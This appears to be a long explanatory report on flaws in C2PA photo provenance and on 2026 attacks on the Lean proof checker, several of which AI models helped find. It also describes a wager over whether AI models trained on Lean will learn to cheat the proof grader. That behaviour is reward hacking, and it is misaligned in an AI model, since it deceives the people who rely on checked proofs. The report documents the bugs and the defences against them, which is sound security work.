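If a manifest is valid and trusted, the holder of a particular key signed the claim, and nothing that the signature covers has changed since. The assertions may still be false, and C2PA states that its standard does not determine whether the recorded history is true.

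A camera pointed at a sharp monitor showing an AI-generated picture will sign the resulting photograph. The signature correctly records that the camera captured those pixels, but a viewer may wrongly conclude that the scene was real. heise online's *Photo news* considers this a minor problem because a picture of the US president taken from a monitor in a village by an unknown person is much less credible than one taken outside the White House by a known agency photographer. Some cameras also record depth information from the autofocus system, which should make a flat screen easier to recognise. The signature check doesn't weigh this evidence, so an editor has to use it to decide whether to believe a picture.

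The signer does not vouch for everything in the file. The specification separates "created" assertions, which it attributes to the signer, from "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere, such as a caption that the photographer typed. Ordinary photo metadata often includes a GPS position. Unless the camera copies that position into a created assertion, the signer is not responsible for its accuracy, even if the hash covers it. An editor checking whether a picture shows Valencia may therefore be looking at a GPS position that nobody has confirmed.

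### The Nikon Z6 III signs an AI-generated picture

Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6 III, a mirrorless camera, on 27 August 2025. The update made the camera the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service, which Nikon intended mainly for media organisations and for creators whose work has to be trustworthy. Owners who registered received a certificate for their camera. Nikon confirmed a flaw on 4 September and then suspended the service.

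The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the Z6 III's function for combining several exposures into one picture accepted image data that the camera had not captured. The camera then signed the result as its own photograph. Horshack first obtained a signature for a picture from a second camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that within weeks he had also obtained one for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

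The pug is obviously not a news photograph, but a signature check doesn't test whether an image is plausible. The hash matched the file, the signature was mathematically correct, and Nikon had issued the certificate. Horshack did this without stealing the key or finding a weakness in the signature method, because the camera held the key and signed his picture with it. The trusted base of a signing camera includes every function that can pass image data on to be signed, and one such function on the Z6 III did not check where the data came from.

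Later in September, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, and that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. This affected authentic photographs as well as forgeries, because a validator could not tell them apart.

The revocation was hard to enforce. The suspension prevented new certificates from being issued, but a camera that already had one could continue to sign until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon turned off its online verification for all its cameras, according to heise online, but other websites continued to accept the forged pictures. C2PA's software library could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced them to check, his pictures correctly failed. He thought that Nikon had done everything it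 could and that the remaining problem lay with the validators. heise online expected little harm because few people used the standard.

The problem with the validators lasted into 2026. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) gave a Nikon-signed AI image to two validators that C2PA lists as conforming to its standard. Adobe's Inspect tool reported a valid signature and Verifieddit reported an invalid one, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

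Nikon's service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6 III in October. The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covers lenses, menu names and exposure faults, but not C2PA.

### The 2026 security analysis

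The Nikon test was part of a broader examination of the standard. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One member works at the US National Security Agency, and another, Neal Krawetz, is a prominent critic of C2PA. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products.

The specification makes two security claims, in their reading. Claim integrity means that a conforming validator can detect tampering with the credentials. Weak file integrity means that it can detect changes to the file outside the excluded bytes. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a provenance system needs three more properties:

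- the signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp;
- validators that use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists reach the same verdict;
- a validator detects a change to any bit of the file, including ordinary metadata.

They conclude that C2PA currently achieves none of the five.

Golaszewski and colleagues found the timestamp problem in the first formal analysis of C2PA. They used CPSA, a program that takes a mathematical model of a protocol and searches for all the essentially different ways it can run when an attacker controls the messages but cannot break the cryptography. It found runs in which the signing device and the validator ended up with different timestamps. This is possible because the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. The team did this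 to a real image, and a public validator displayed the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp authority confirms only the present time, so a replacement should make a picture look newer, not older. Someone could still use this to pass off an old photograph of a flood as today's.

Revocation is the most serious failure, because it determines whether a compromised key ever stops working. The specification allows only one way to check for it, in which the validator queries the certificate's issuer about that particular certificate. Because the query can reveal who is looking at whose pictures, the specification makes the check optional. It forbids the main alternative, downloading a list of all revoked certificates and searching it locally, which Golaszewski and colleagues argue would protect privacy better. Under version 2.3, a manifest can count as valid as long as the validator has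 not received the answer "revoked", even if it never checked.

Signatures also don't protect bytes that are excluded from the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the GPS position so that people can remove it later without breaking the signature. When the researchers changed the position in a signed Pixel photograph, a conforming validator detected nothing and displayed the false location. This is consistent with the specification, which includes no guarantees about excluded bytes, but few viewers will know that the map position next to a valid signature is unprotected. The researchers suggest using additional signatures to allow such removals instead.

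They also found that validators gave conflicting results on whether the same file was valid, and even on whether AI had made it. One cause was that files did not record which version of the specification they followed. The conformance programme did not prevent this. According to the analysis, it relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without anyone testing the product or reading its source code, and it sets no security requirements for validators.

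Some signatures expired. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months.

These demonstrations are convincing because the team carried them out on real files with public tools, but they do not show how often anyone exploits the flaws. The claim that C2PA fails all five goals needs qualifying, because none of the worked examples in the team's summary changes signed bytes without detection, and the researchers describe the underlying cryptography as battle-tested. Claim integrity fails because validators may keep accepting a key after its owner has revoked it. If the key is uncompromised and the device signs only what it should, the signature protects what it covers. Golaszewski and colleagues nevertheless advise against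 relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until the problems are fixed, and the Nikon case supports that advice wherever a single forgery could do great harm.

### C2PA's changes and its defence

Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the researchers' suggestions. The researchers say version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Version 2.3 lets a camera or program record which version of the specification it used. This could reduce disagreements between validators, but the field is optional and a validator may ignore it. Version 2.3 also added more ways to exclude bytes from a hash. It recommends that manufacturers include ordinary metadata in the hash where possible, and copy values they are prepared to vouch for into a signed assertion.

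C2PA had set out its position in September 2025, seven months before the analysis appeared. It regards the standard as a record of history that complements fact-checking and forensic work, and calls it "not a cure-all for misinformation". It defends its use of certificates by noting that web browsers and signed PDFs have relied on the same technology for decades. It distinguishes the specification from the products that implement it. On this view, the Nikon flaw was a fault in one camera, and the conformance programme exists to catch such faults.

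The defence works better for cameras than for validators. C2PA describes security requirements for products that create manifests. The certificate records a product's security level, so a validator can tell a well-protected device from a weak one. The complaint about missing requirements concerns validators, the products that read manifests. If the specification makes the revocation check optional, a validator that skips it still complies with the specification.

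Under C2PA, a manifest with a trusted timestamp can remain valid after the signing certificate expires. Someone can add the timestamp after signing, but only before the certificate expires, and a photographer or a small archive could easily forget to do so.

### Contradictory manifests and watermarks

The standard does not require signers to disclose that a picture came from an AI model. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) studied pictures whose manifest omits this disclosure but whose pixels contain a watermark identifying them as AI-generated, a conflict they call an "Integrity Clash". Both checks succeed, and nobody sees the contradiction because each tool checks only one of the two signals.

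The researchers generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and marked them with Pixel Seal, an open-source watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in the pixels. They then gave the same marked images two different manifests, an accurate one stating that an AI model had created the image and a misleading one stating only that a photo editor had edited it. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a separate group that Adobe and others founded in 2019, has a public verification website. It identified the image with the accurate manifest as AI-generated, but displayed the image with the misleading manifest as edited by a human, without mentioning AI.

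The remedy that Nemecek and colleagues propose is to run both checks and compare the answers. If the manifest is valid, contains no disclosure of AI, and comes with an AI watermark, their program flags the image. They tested it on 3,500 files, made up of seven versions of each of the 500 images:

- without a watermark or manifest;
- with a watermark only;
- with a watermark and the honest manifest;
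- with a watermark and the misleading manifest;
- three more with the misleading manifest, after JPEG compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

The program classified all 3,500 correctly.

The detector had a wide margin. It counts a watermark as present if at least 192 of the 256 bits (75 percent) match the expected pattern. In unmarked images about half the bits matched, as expected by chance. If each bit matches independently with even odds, an unmarked image reaches 192 matches less than once in 10^15 times. In every marked image, at least 90 percent of the bits still matched after any of the three kinds of damage.

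A perfect score on this material is weaker evidence than it seems. The 3,500 files contain only 500 different pictures, all from one model and all tested with one watermark. None was a camera photograph, so the study did not examine how the program treats the honest signed pictures the standard is meant to protect. The researchers also signed every manifest with a homemade certificate. The verification website showed a warning that the issuer was unrecognised, and in C2PA's terms the manifests were at most valid, not trusted. Nemecek and colleagues reasonably expect the warning to disappear with a certificate from a recognised program, but they did not test this.

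Since version 2.1, C2PA has required a standard manifest to record that a program either created the file or opened an existing one. The misleading manifest in the study records only an edit, so a validator that enforced this rule should have rejected it. The website did not flag the omission, which fits the finding that validators apply the rules unevenly.

The largest limitation is that the simulated attacker left the watermark in place. Someone who wants to deceive people would want to remove it, and Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that generative models can remove many kinds of invisible watermark with little visible damage. An image with a misleading manifest and no watermark would pass the joint check, and the researchers concede that this may be more dangerous than a clash between manifest and watermark. The joint check is therefore most useful against carelessness, for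 example when someone retouches an AI image in a program that signs its exports, without thinking about the label.

A watermark can also make a genuine photograph look AI-generated, because Pixel Seal is open source and anyone can add its mark. A random image would almost never contain the mark, but finding it doesn't prove that an image is AI-generated, just as a correct check digit doesn't prove that a passport is genuine.

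### Microsoft's proposal for combining signals

In January 2026, Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, published *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study of how signatures, watermarks and fingerprints work together. They conclude that none of the three is reliable enough alone. They recommend that public tools display a result only if it reaches what they call high confidence. To reach it, either the file must still have a manifest that passes validation, or a watermark in the pixels must contain an identifier that leads to a valid manifest in a repository.

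The second route is meant for pictures that have lost their manifest. If a website has compressed the picture, the stored manifest still has a valid signature, but its hash no longer matches the copy, so only the watermark connects the picture to its manifest. An attacker who copied the watermark into another picture could make the wrong manifest appear. A thumbnail in the manifest would let viewers notice the mismatch if they looked at it.

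The team does not consider fingerprints high confidence, because matches are inexact and storing fingerprints for everything would be expensive. They are still useful to investigators who can examine each match by hand.

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look genuine. For example, someone could try to discredit a real photograph by making a trivial change to it with an AI tool, so that viewers see an AI label. The team recommends showing which part of the picture changed, to help readers see when, for example, only a patch of sky was altered.

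If anyone can use a watermark detector, an attacker can keep making small changes to an image, testing it each time, until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before companies open such detectors to the public. A signature check can be public without this risk, because a forger learns nothing useful about the key from submitting false signatures, however many they try.

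The team says that high-confidence results are not feasible when an ordinary offline device, such as a camera, adds the provenance, because its owner can tamper with the hardware and software. It recommends secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that guard the key and the signing process. An enclave makes it harder to extract a key, but it would prevent a flaw like Nikon's only if it also controlled which image data reached the signing step. The team still wants validation tools to display signatures from offline devices, but in a way that discourages people from relying too heavily on weakly protected ones. It expects highly capable attackers, such as states, to defeat all three methods.

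### Few photographs carry a signature

More cameras now support the standard. In May, Canon (2026) announced a system that issues certificates and timestamps for pictures from two of its professional models. The system is for news organisations, starting with those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Goedecke reports that Google's Pixel 10 is the only phone that signs photographs by default, and that the iPhone does not sign them at all.

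The best available figure for how often C2PA is used comes from FotoForensics, an image analysis website that Krawetz runs. It receives about 900,000 pictures a year, and around 600 of them, or one in 1,500, have C2PA metadata. Almost all of those are AI-generated images that their generator labelled. People upload pictures to this site to have them examined, so the proportion elsewhere may differ, but signed photographs are still rare.

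Many photographs also lose their signatures in transit. C2PA's security guidance says the standard does not protect against the complete removal of a manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove it. Goedecke gives the example of a picture that loses its manifest when sent as a Facebook message. Storing manifests would also cost platforms money, because each adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file.

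The fewer genuine photographs are signed, the less a missing signature suggests a forgery. Suppose that forgers never sign and that 90 percent of genuine photographs reach the viewer with a signature. A missing signature then multiplies the odds of a forgery by ten. If platforms remove half of the signatures on the way, the factor drops to 1.8. If only one genuine photograph in 1,500 has a signature, the factor is 1.0007, and a viewer learns practically nothing from a missing one. Someone with an AI image can then delete its label, leaving it unsigned like most other pictures. Goedecke concludes that C2PA will become useful only when nearly all cameras sign and social media companies keep the metadata, which he expects to take many years.

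A newspaper can already use signed files that come directly from its own photographers, because it knows which camera to expect, no platform has processed the file, and it can insist on validators that check for revocation. For the wider public, legislation may increase adoption. Young and colleagues write that the California AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to preserve provenance data from January 2027 where technically feasible, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer it as an option from January 2028. They warn that the law's wording could also cover ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

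## The false Collatz disproof and other attacks on proof checkers

A camera's signature is only as reliable as the device that holds the key. A machine-checked proof involves no key, and no valid proof of a false statement exists, but proof-checking software has bugs. In 2026 people found about ten ways to get a false proof past some part of Lean, the proof assistant that AI developers use most, in most cases with an AI model's help. The best-known false proof is a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Two separately written checkers accepted it in July.

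### How Lean checks a two-line theorem

Lean's standard library contains a theorem much like this one:

```
theorem add_succ (n m : Nat) :
    n + m.succ = (n + m).succ := rfl
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, and `m.succ` is the successor of m, the number after it. With n = 2 and m = 3, the theorem states that 2 + 4 is the number after 5. The whole proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means that the two sides are the same once Lean has computed them.

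Lean defines the natural numbers as an inductive type, which is a type given by a list of ways to build its members. This list has two entries: zero is a natural number, and so is the successor of any natural number. Addition has two rules: adding zero to n gives n, and adding the successor of m to n gives the successor of n + m.

Before the kernel checks the proof, a larger part of Lean, the elaborator, translates this text into a proof term, which is an expression in the kernel's small language. The elaborator fills in what the author left out, for example that the plus sign means addition of numbers and not of matrices. In longer proofs it also runs tactics, which are programs that search for missing steps. For this theorem, the term is a function that takes any n and m and returns a proof that (n + m).succ equals itself.

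In Lean's logic a statement is a type and a proof is a member of that type, so checking a proof means checking types. A compiler does a similar check when it rejects code that multiplies a name by a date. Here the kernel works out the type of the proof term, which is (n + m).succ = (n + m).succ, and compares it with the theorem. The right-hand sides are identical. The theorem's left-hand side is n + m.succ, which the second rule of addition turns into (n + m).succ, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the theorem had been n + m.succ = n.succ, the kernel would have had to match n + m with n. No rule makes those equal for an unknown m, so the kernel would have rejected the proof.

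Lean also has a type called False, which has no way to build a member. To prove something about every member of an inductive type, one proves it for each way of building a member. The natural numbers require two cases and False requires none, so anyone who has a member of False can prove any statement. The same thing happens in arithmetic. If 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 7 gives 0 = 7, and multiplying by other numbers shows that every number equals zero.

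A kernel that accepts one proof of False will therefore accept a proof of the Collatz conjecture, a proof of its negation, and a proof that a piece of aircraft software never crashes. Proofs that don't exploit the flaw are still valid, but the kernel's approval doesn't distinguish them from proofs that do until somebody rechecks them with a repaired version.

### Code that runs before the kernel

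A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use these programs to write new tactics or introduce notation. The kernel rejects any invalid proof that a tactic produces, but these programs can also write to the disk or change the meaning of later text. A line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem can then state something trivial. Lean's reference manual warns that building a determined attacker's library without protection can compromise the whole computer, which would make any further check meaningless.

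The manual describes four checks of increasing strictness. The simplest is a blue double tick in the editor, which shows that the kernel has accepted a proof. The user can then list the axioms (statements accepted without proof) that the theorem depends on. Lean has three standard axioms, and the list also reveals any step that the author left unproved. Next, a program called lean4checker runs the compiled proof through the kernel again. The last check, a tool called comparator, is for proofs whose author may be trying to deceive, and the manual includes unreviewed AI output in this category.

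In January, James Hanson showed why the third check is not enough against an attacker. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem with a value that Lean had stored as a natural number but that was malformed in memory. The kernel's fast arithmetic produced a contradiction, because it evaluated this number as neither greater than a certain bound nor less than or equal to it. Both lean4checker and a similar tool, SafeVerify, accepted the proof because they loaded the compiled file with the malformed number intact. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours.

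Comparator rejected the proof because it writes everything out as text before checking it. In the text, the malformed value became 4,294,967,296, an ordinary number well below the bound, so the argument no longer worked. Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, said in the same discussion that nobody could protect the kernel against every trick of this kind. Loading a stranger's compiled file puts data the stranger chose directly into the checker's memory, so he thinks the only consistent defence is never to load one.

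### Checking a stranger's proof with comparator

The documentation in Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure:

1. The user writes a trusted "challenge" file that contains the theorem's statement, with a placeholder instead of a proof.
2. Comparator builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the rest of the computer.
3. An exporter writes both out as plain text in the kernel's language.
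4. Comparator confirms that the statement is the same in both files, including every definition on which it depends.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
6. It runs the exported proof through the official kernel and, if the user wishes, through a second kernel called nanoda.

The exported text contains no code that could run. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion about testing checkers opened by Breitner (2026), Hanson noted that the two-line theorem above takes 572 lines to export. Every piece of every expression has its own entry, and the file includes all the definitions that the theorem needs.

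A theorem that passes has the same statement as the challenge, uses no forbidden axiom, and has a proof that the kernel accepts. This guarantee assumes that the sandbox works, that the challenge states what the user meant to ask, and that the kernel is correct. Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which makes them easy to cheat. Suppose a challenge asks for a definition of "the answer" and a proof that the conjecture holds exactly when the answer does. The user wants "true" or "false", but a solver can define the answer as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation therefore requires someone to review every such definition.

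Running nanoda as well weakens the assumption about the kernel, because only one of the two then has to be correct. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda from scratch in the programming language Rust. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, almost twice as fast as the official kernel, so the second check adds little time. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean, another complete checker, in Lean so that people can prove theorems about the checker itself. It runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel, according to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024). Bailey's guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* compares using several checkers to a Venn diagram. Each circle contains everything that one checker accepts, and the user has to trust only the region where all the circles overlap.

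### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception, and a disproof would have to show that one exists.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It left no step unproved and depended on no axioms. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported a bug in the kernel. His version did not mention the Collatz conjecture, which showed that the original contained no discovery about numbers.

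Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, had a fix ready one hour after the report. He traces the error to nested inductive types in an account that skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. These are types whose members contain further members inside some other type. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person together with a list of family trees. To process this definition, the kernel makes an internal copy of the list type, specialised to family trees, and checks the copy.

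A type like "list of ..." has a gap for another type, called a parameter. The parameter normally affects what the type contains, so a list of numbers contains numbers. But Lean allows phantom parameters, which appear in a type's name and have no effect on its contents. The kernel left phantom parameters out of its internal copy, so it didn't type-check whatever the author had put in the gap. An attacker could put a badly typed expression there, get the kernel to treat a member of one type as a member of another, and derive False.

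Ordinary Lean text cannot trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the parameter and reports an error. An attacker has to write a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. Exporting the proof did not remove the bad expression, because the exporter copied it unchanged as ordinary data. The trick worked even through comparator, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.2.

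Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had a different bug. A projection is an expression that extracts one field from a record, such as the year from a date, and it names the kind of record it applies to. Nanoda did not compare that name with the actual record, so it would have allowed a proof to extract the "year" from something that was not a date. The false proof put a faulty projection in the parameter, which the official kernel did not check, so the same expression got past both checkers through unrelated bugs.

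Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that his AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models had become good enough to find them. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had adapted its code for inductive types from that kernel.

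The security researcher Jonathan Brossard then built a separate demonstration that proves 0 = 1. His warning to security specialists, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), points out that governments certify products such as smart cards under an international security standard whose highest levels require formal proofs. Any such proofs produced with Lean would need rechecking. Lean had released a stable version containing the fix on 28 July, although Brossard's warning of 2 August states that there was none. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) rates the severity at 6.8 out of 10. An attack works only if the victim builds a project containing the attacker's code.

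Brossard concludes that an independent recheck was not sufficient in this case. De Moura concludes more hopefully that independent checking still works, because the attack needed two different bugs and one of them was already fixed. Both are right about what happened, but people should be careful about putting a number on the protection. If two checkers each independently miss one accidental error in a thousand, together they miss only one in a million. This calculation does not apply to a proof that somebody has designed to pass both, just as the odds of guessing a check digit do not apply to a forger who can compute it. Protection against such an attack depends on whether both checkers would accept any one proof of a false statement, and on how hard that proof is to find.

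### Other flaws found in 2026

On 22 July, three days before the Collatz disproof appeared, Lean released a fix for a bug in its handling of opaque definitions, which are hidden from later proofs. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* explains that the kernel did not check whether such a definition was self-contained, so an attacker could define a member of False by referring to an assumption that nobody had made. The Lean notice plays down the danger because the attack needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get false proofs accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

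Close inspection of the kernel after the Collatz case turned up more bugs. The Lean release notes of 10 August list twelve changes to the kernel and describe five as fixing soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of the five, the Collatz bug and one concerning the levels into which Lean sorts its types, could also make comparator accept an invalid proof when it ran only the official kernel.

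Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's notes of 21 August describe the fixes. One bug was in the test for whether two expressions are equal. The test sometimes misses a true equality, which is harmless. But the kernel also stored earlier results and chained them together, so the outcome for the same pair could change from "no" to "yes" depending on what it had compared before. A specially constructed input used this to create a type whose reasoning rule contradicted its behaviour. An OpenAI agent produced two different attacks from this bug.

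Another bug was in the kernel's test for whether something is a proposition. When the test was inconclusive, the kernel treated the result as "no" instead of rejecting the input, which let an attacker skip a safeguard. Nanoda had the same bug and accepted the same false proof, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have it. C2PA's optional revocation check has a similar weakness.

Selsam's third route exploited Lean's memory management. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and reuses the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it returned to zero after about 4.3 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could deliberately trigger this, corrupt an object that was still in use, and obtain a proof of False. The same August release replaced an outdated library for arithmetic on large numbers,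 because old versions had errors that could make Lean accept wrong results. Both problems were in the trusted base, though a review of the logical rules would not have found them.

In September, after Anthropic had announced a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of the same theorem. According to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the company found the flaw behind it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The flaw was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. The function's logical definition gives an empty string for a cut at an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

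Lean can carry out calculations either step by step in the logic or by running compiled code, which is faster. The false proof used both methods, got an empty string from one and a non-empty string from the other, and derived a contradiction. The kernel worked correctly. Results from compiled code enter a proof as an extra axiom, so anyone who read the false theorem's list of axioms could see that its proof relied on the compiler, although the editor still showed blue ticks. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days.

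### More kernels or smaller ones

De Moura's response is to have many kernels. A Lean presentation from June lists four and invites anyone to add another to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs checkers on the same test files. If two checkers disagree about a file, at least one of them has a bug that its developers might otherwise never have noticed. After the Collatz disproof, Lean's developers promised more money for independent checkers. De Moura wrote of the attacks, "This is going to keep happening," because AI models are so good at exploiting such bugs.

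Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He says that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and another could turn up tomorrow, so he is not gloating. He objects to how much Lean's kernel has to do. Isabelle and the similar system HOL Light, whose kernel has only about 500 lines, have no built-in rules for nested inductive types. Programs outside the kernel construct these types from a few basic principles and have to prove every property they need. A mistake in such a program can make the construction fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

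The 2026 bugs support both positions. The table shows what would still have stopped a false proof in each of the main cases.

| Date | Fault | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| January | Malformed number in a compiled file | Exporting the proof as text |
| 22 July | Opaque definition with an unstated assumption | Comparator |
| 28 July | Unchecked parameter in nested types | An up-to-date nanoda |
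| 21 August | Stored results of equality tests | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Undecided test for propositions | Probably lean4lean |
| 21 August | Overflowing memory counter | Any kernel not built on Lean's runtime |
| September | Compiled code that disagreed with the logic | Reading the list of axioms |

No attack in the table gets past every defence, which supports de Moura's position. A smaller kernel would not have prevented the memory fault, because the fault was in the software that runs the kernel. A checker written in another language was unaffected. But four of the twelve kernel changes of 10 August concern inductive types, which Paulson would move out of the kernel. Some of the repairs also make the kernel larger, because it now checks the reasoning rules it generates for each inductive type instead of installing them unchecked.

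A small kernel like HOL Light's also has drawbacks. HOL Light normally doesn't keep the proof of a theorem, so a second checker has nothing to recheck, and users who want to calculate with a function have to reason through the steps outside the kernel. Lean keeps each proof as data that another program can recheck, and its kernel can evaluate recursive functions directly.

Separate kernels are also less independent than they look. Lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug through copied code, and nanoda shared the faulty test for propositions even though Bailey had written it separately. Lean also has no complete written definition of which proofs are valid. Breitner asked in February whether a checker should imitate the official kernel down to its oddities, and he had no ready answer. If developers settle doubtful cases by consulting the official kernel, they may copy its mistakes.

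Breitner has since developed a tool, lean-inductive-models, that combines the two approaches. It translates Lean's inductive types into simpler constructions so that a checker can verify them with fewer built-in rules. It caught both attacks that the OpenAI agent derived from the equality test. According to the Lean release notes of 14 September, all three of Selsam's bugs required a deliberately constructed input. They are therefore little threat to someone who writes proofs only for their own use, but they are a concern for people who check proofs from strangers or AI models, and far more people do that now than when Lean's developers designed the kernel.

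### A $256 wager

Max and Thomas, two specialists in formal proof, have publicly bet $256 on whether a false proof could fool experts. Max wins if, within a year of the announcement, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but is wrong, and nobody discovers the error for at least 48 hours. The proof must also attract discussion on Lean's online forum, for example because it claims an important result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining it. The loser will pay the stake to a charity of the winner's choice.

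Max has worked in both formal methods and computer security. He expects AI companies to train their models heavily on Lean proofs, because a computer can grade them, and he expects some models to learn to cheat the grader. He wonders whether any of the bugs that OpenAI reported were found this way. His security work has taught him that determined attackers find attacks nobody has considered, such as disturbing a memory chip until a stored bit changes. He doubts that reviewers will spot a well-hidden trick, since people are bad at finding malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent.

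Thomas writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. He agrees that more bugs exist and that AI models will exploit them, but he thinks experts would find the cheating quickly. Lean lets a programmer inspect a proof at every stage, and a trick that works at one stage tends to cause a visible problem at another. He gives the example of the Collatz disproof, where anyone who wrote out the faulty definition as ordinary Lean text got an error message before the kernel was involved. The functions that let a program interfere with Lean have distinctive names, which a simple text search can find. Investigators can also load an exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it without running any of the attacker's code.

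Thomas's argument is strongest for short proofs. He admits that it is weaker when a trick is buried in a very large proof, and a model can easily produce 100 million lines. He also says he has given less thought to theorems whose formal statement doesn't mean what people suppose. The bet covers these subtle misstatements, so Max could win without anyone finding another bug in Lean.

The Collatz disproof came before the bet and does not count towards it. The bug was reported three days after the disproof was published, which is longer than 48 hours, but experts may not have looked at the disproof straight away. Max says that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. He adds that Kumar used it as a joke to help launch a company whose product relies on a competing, formally verified checker. The bet was apparently still open in early December 2026, since its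 one-year term cannot end before the summer of 2027 and no qualifying proof seems to have appeared.

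## Checking the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Max and Thomas bet on whether a false Lean proof could fool experts. In November 2026 the experts had to examine a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was far too long for anyone to read. They certified it in about a day, using tools that Lean's developers had strengthened after the summer's attacks.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, says where a function called zeta equals zero. When s is a number greater than 1, zeta is the sum of an endless series:

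ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This function can be extended in exactly one well-behaved way to all the complex numbers except s = 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, which serve as its coordinates on a plane. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and every other negative even number. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½, which puts them on a single vertical line.

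The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error for primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is one million. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

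### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a 14-part archive of Lean code containing a proof he found with Claude. He published no conventional paper. Maier reports that in the note Alpöge dates the work from 6 October to 16 November and credits Claude with the decisive idea. Alpöge also admits there that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and he mentions a written version of more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

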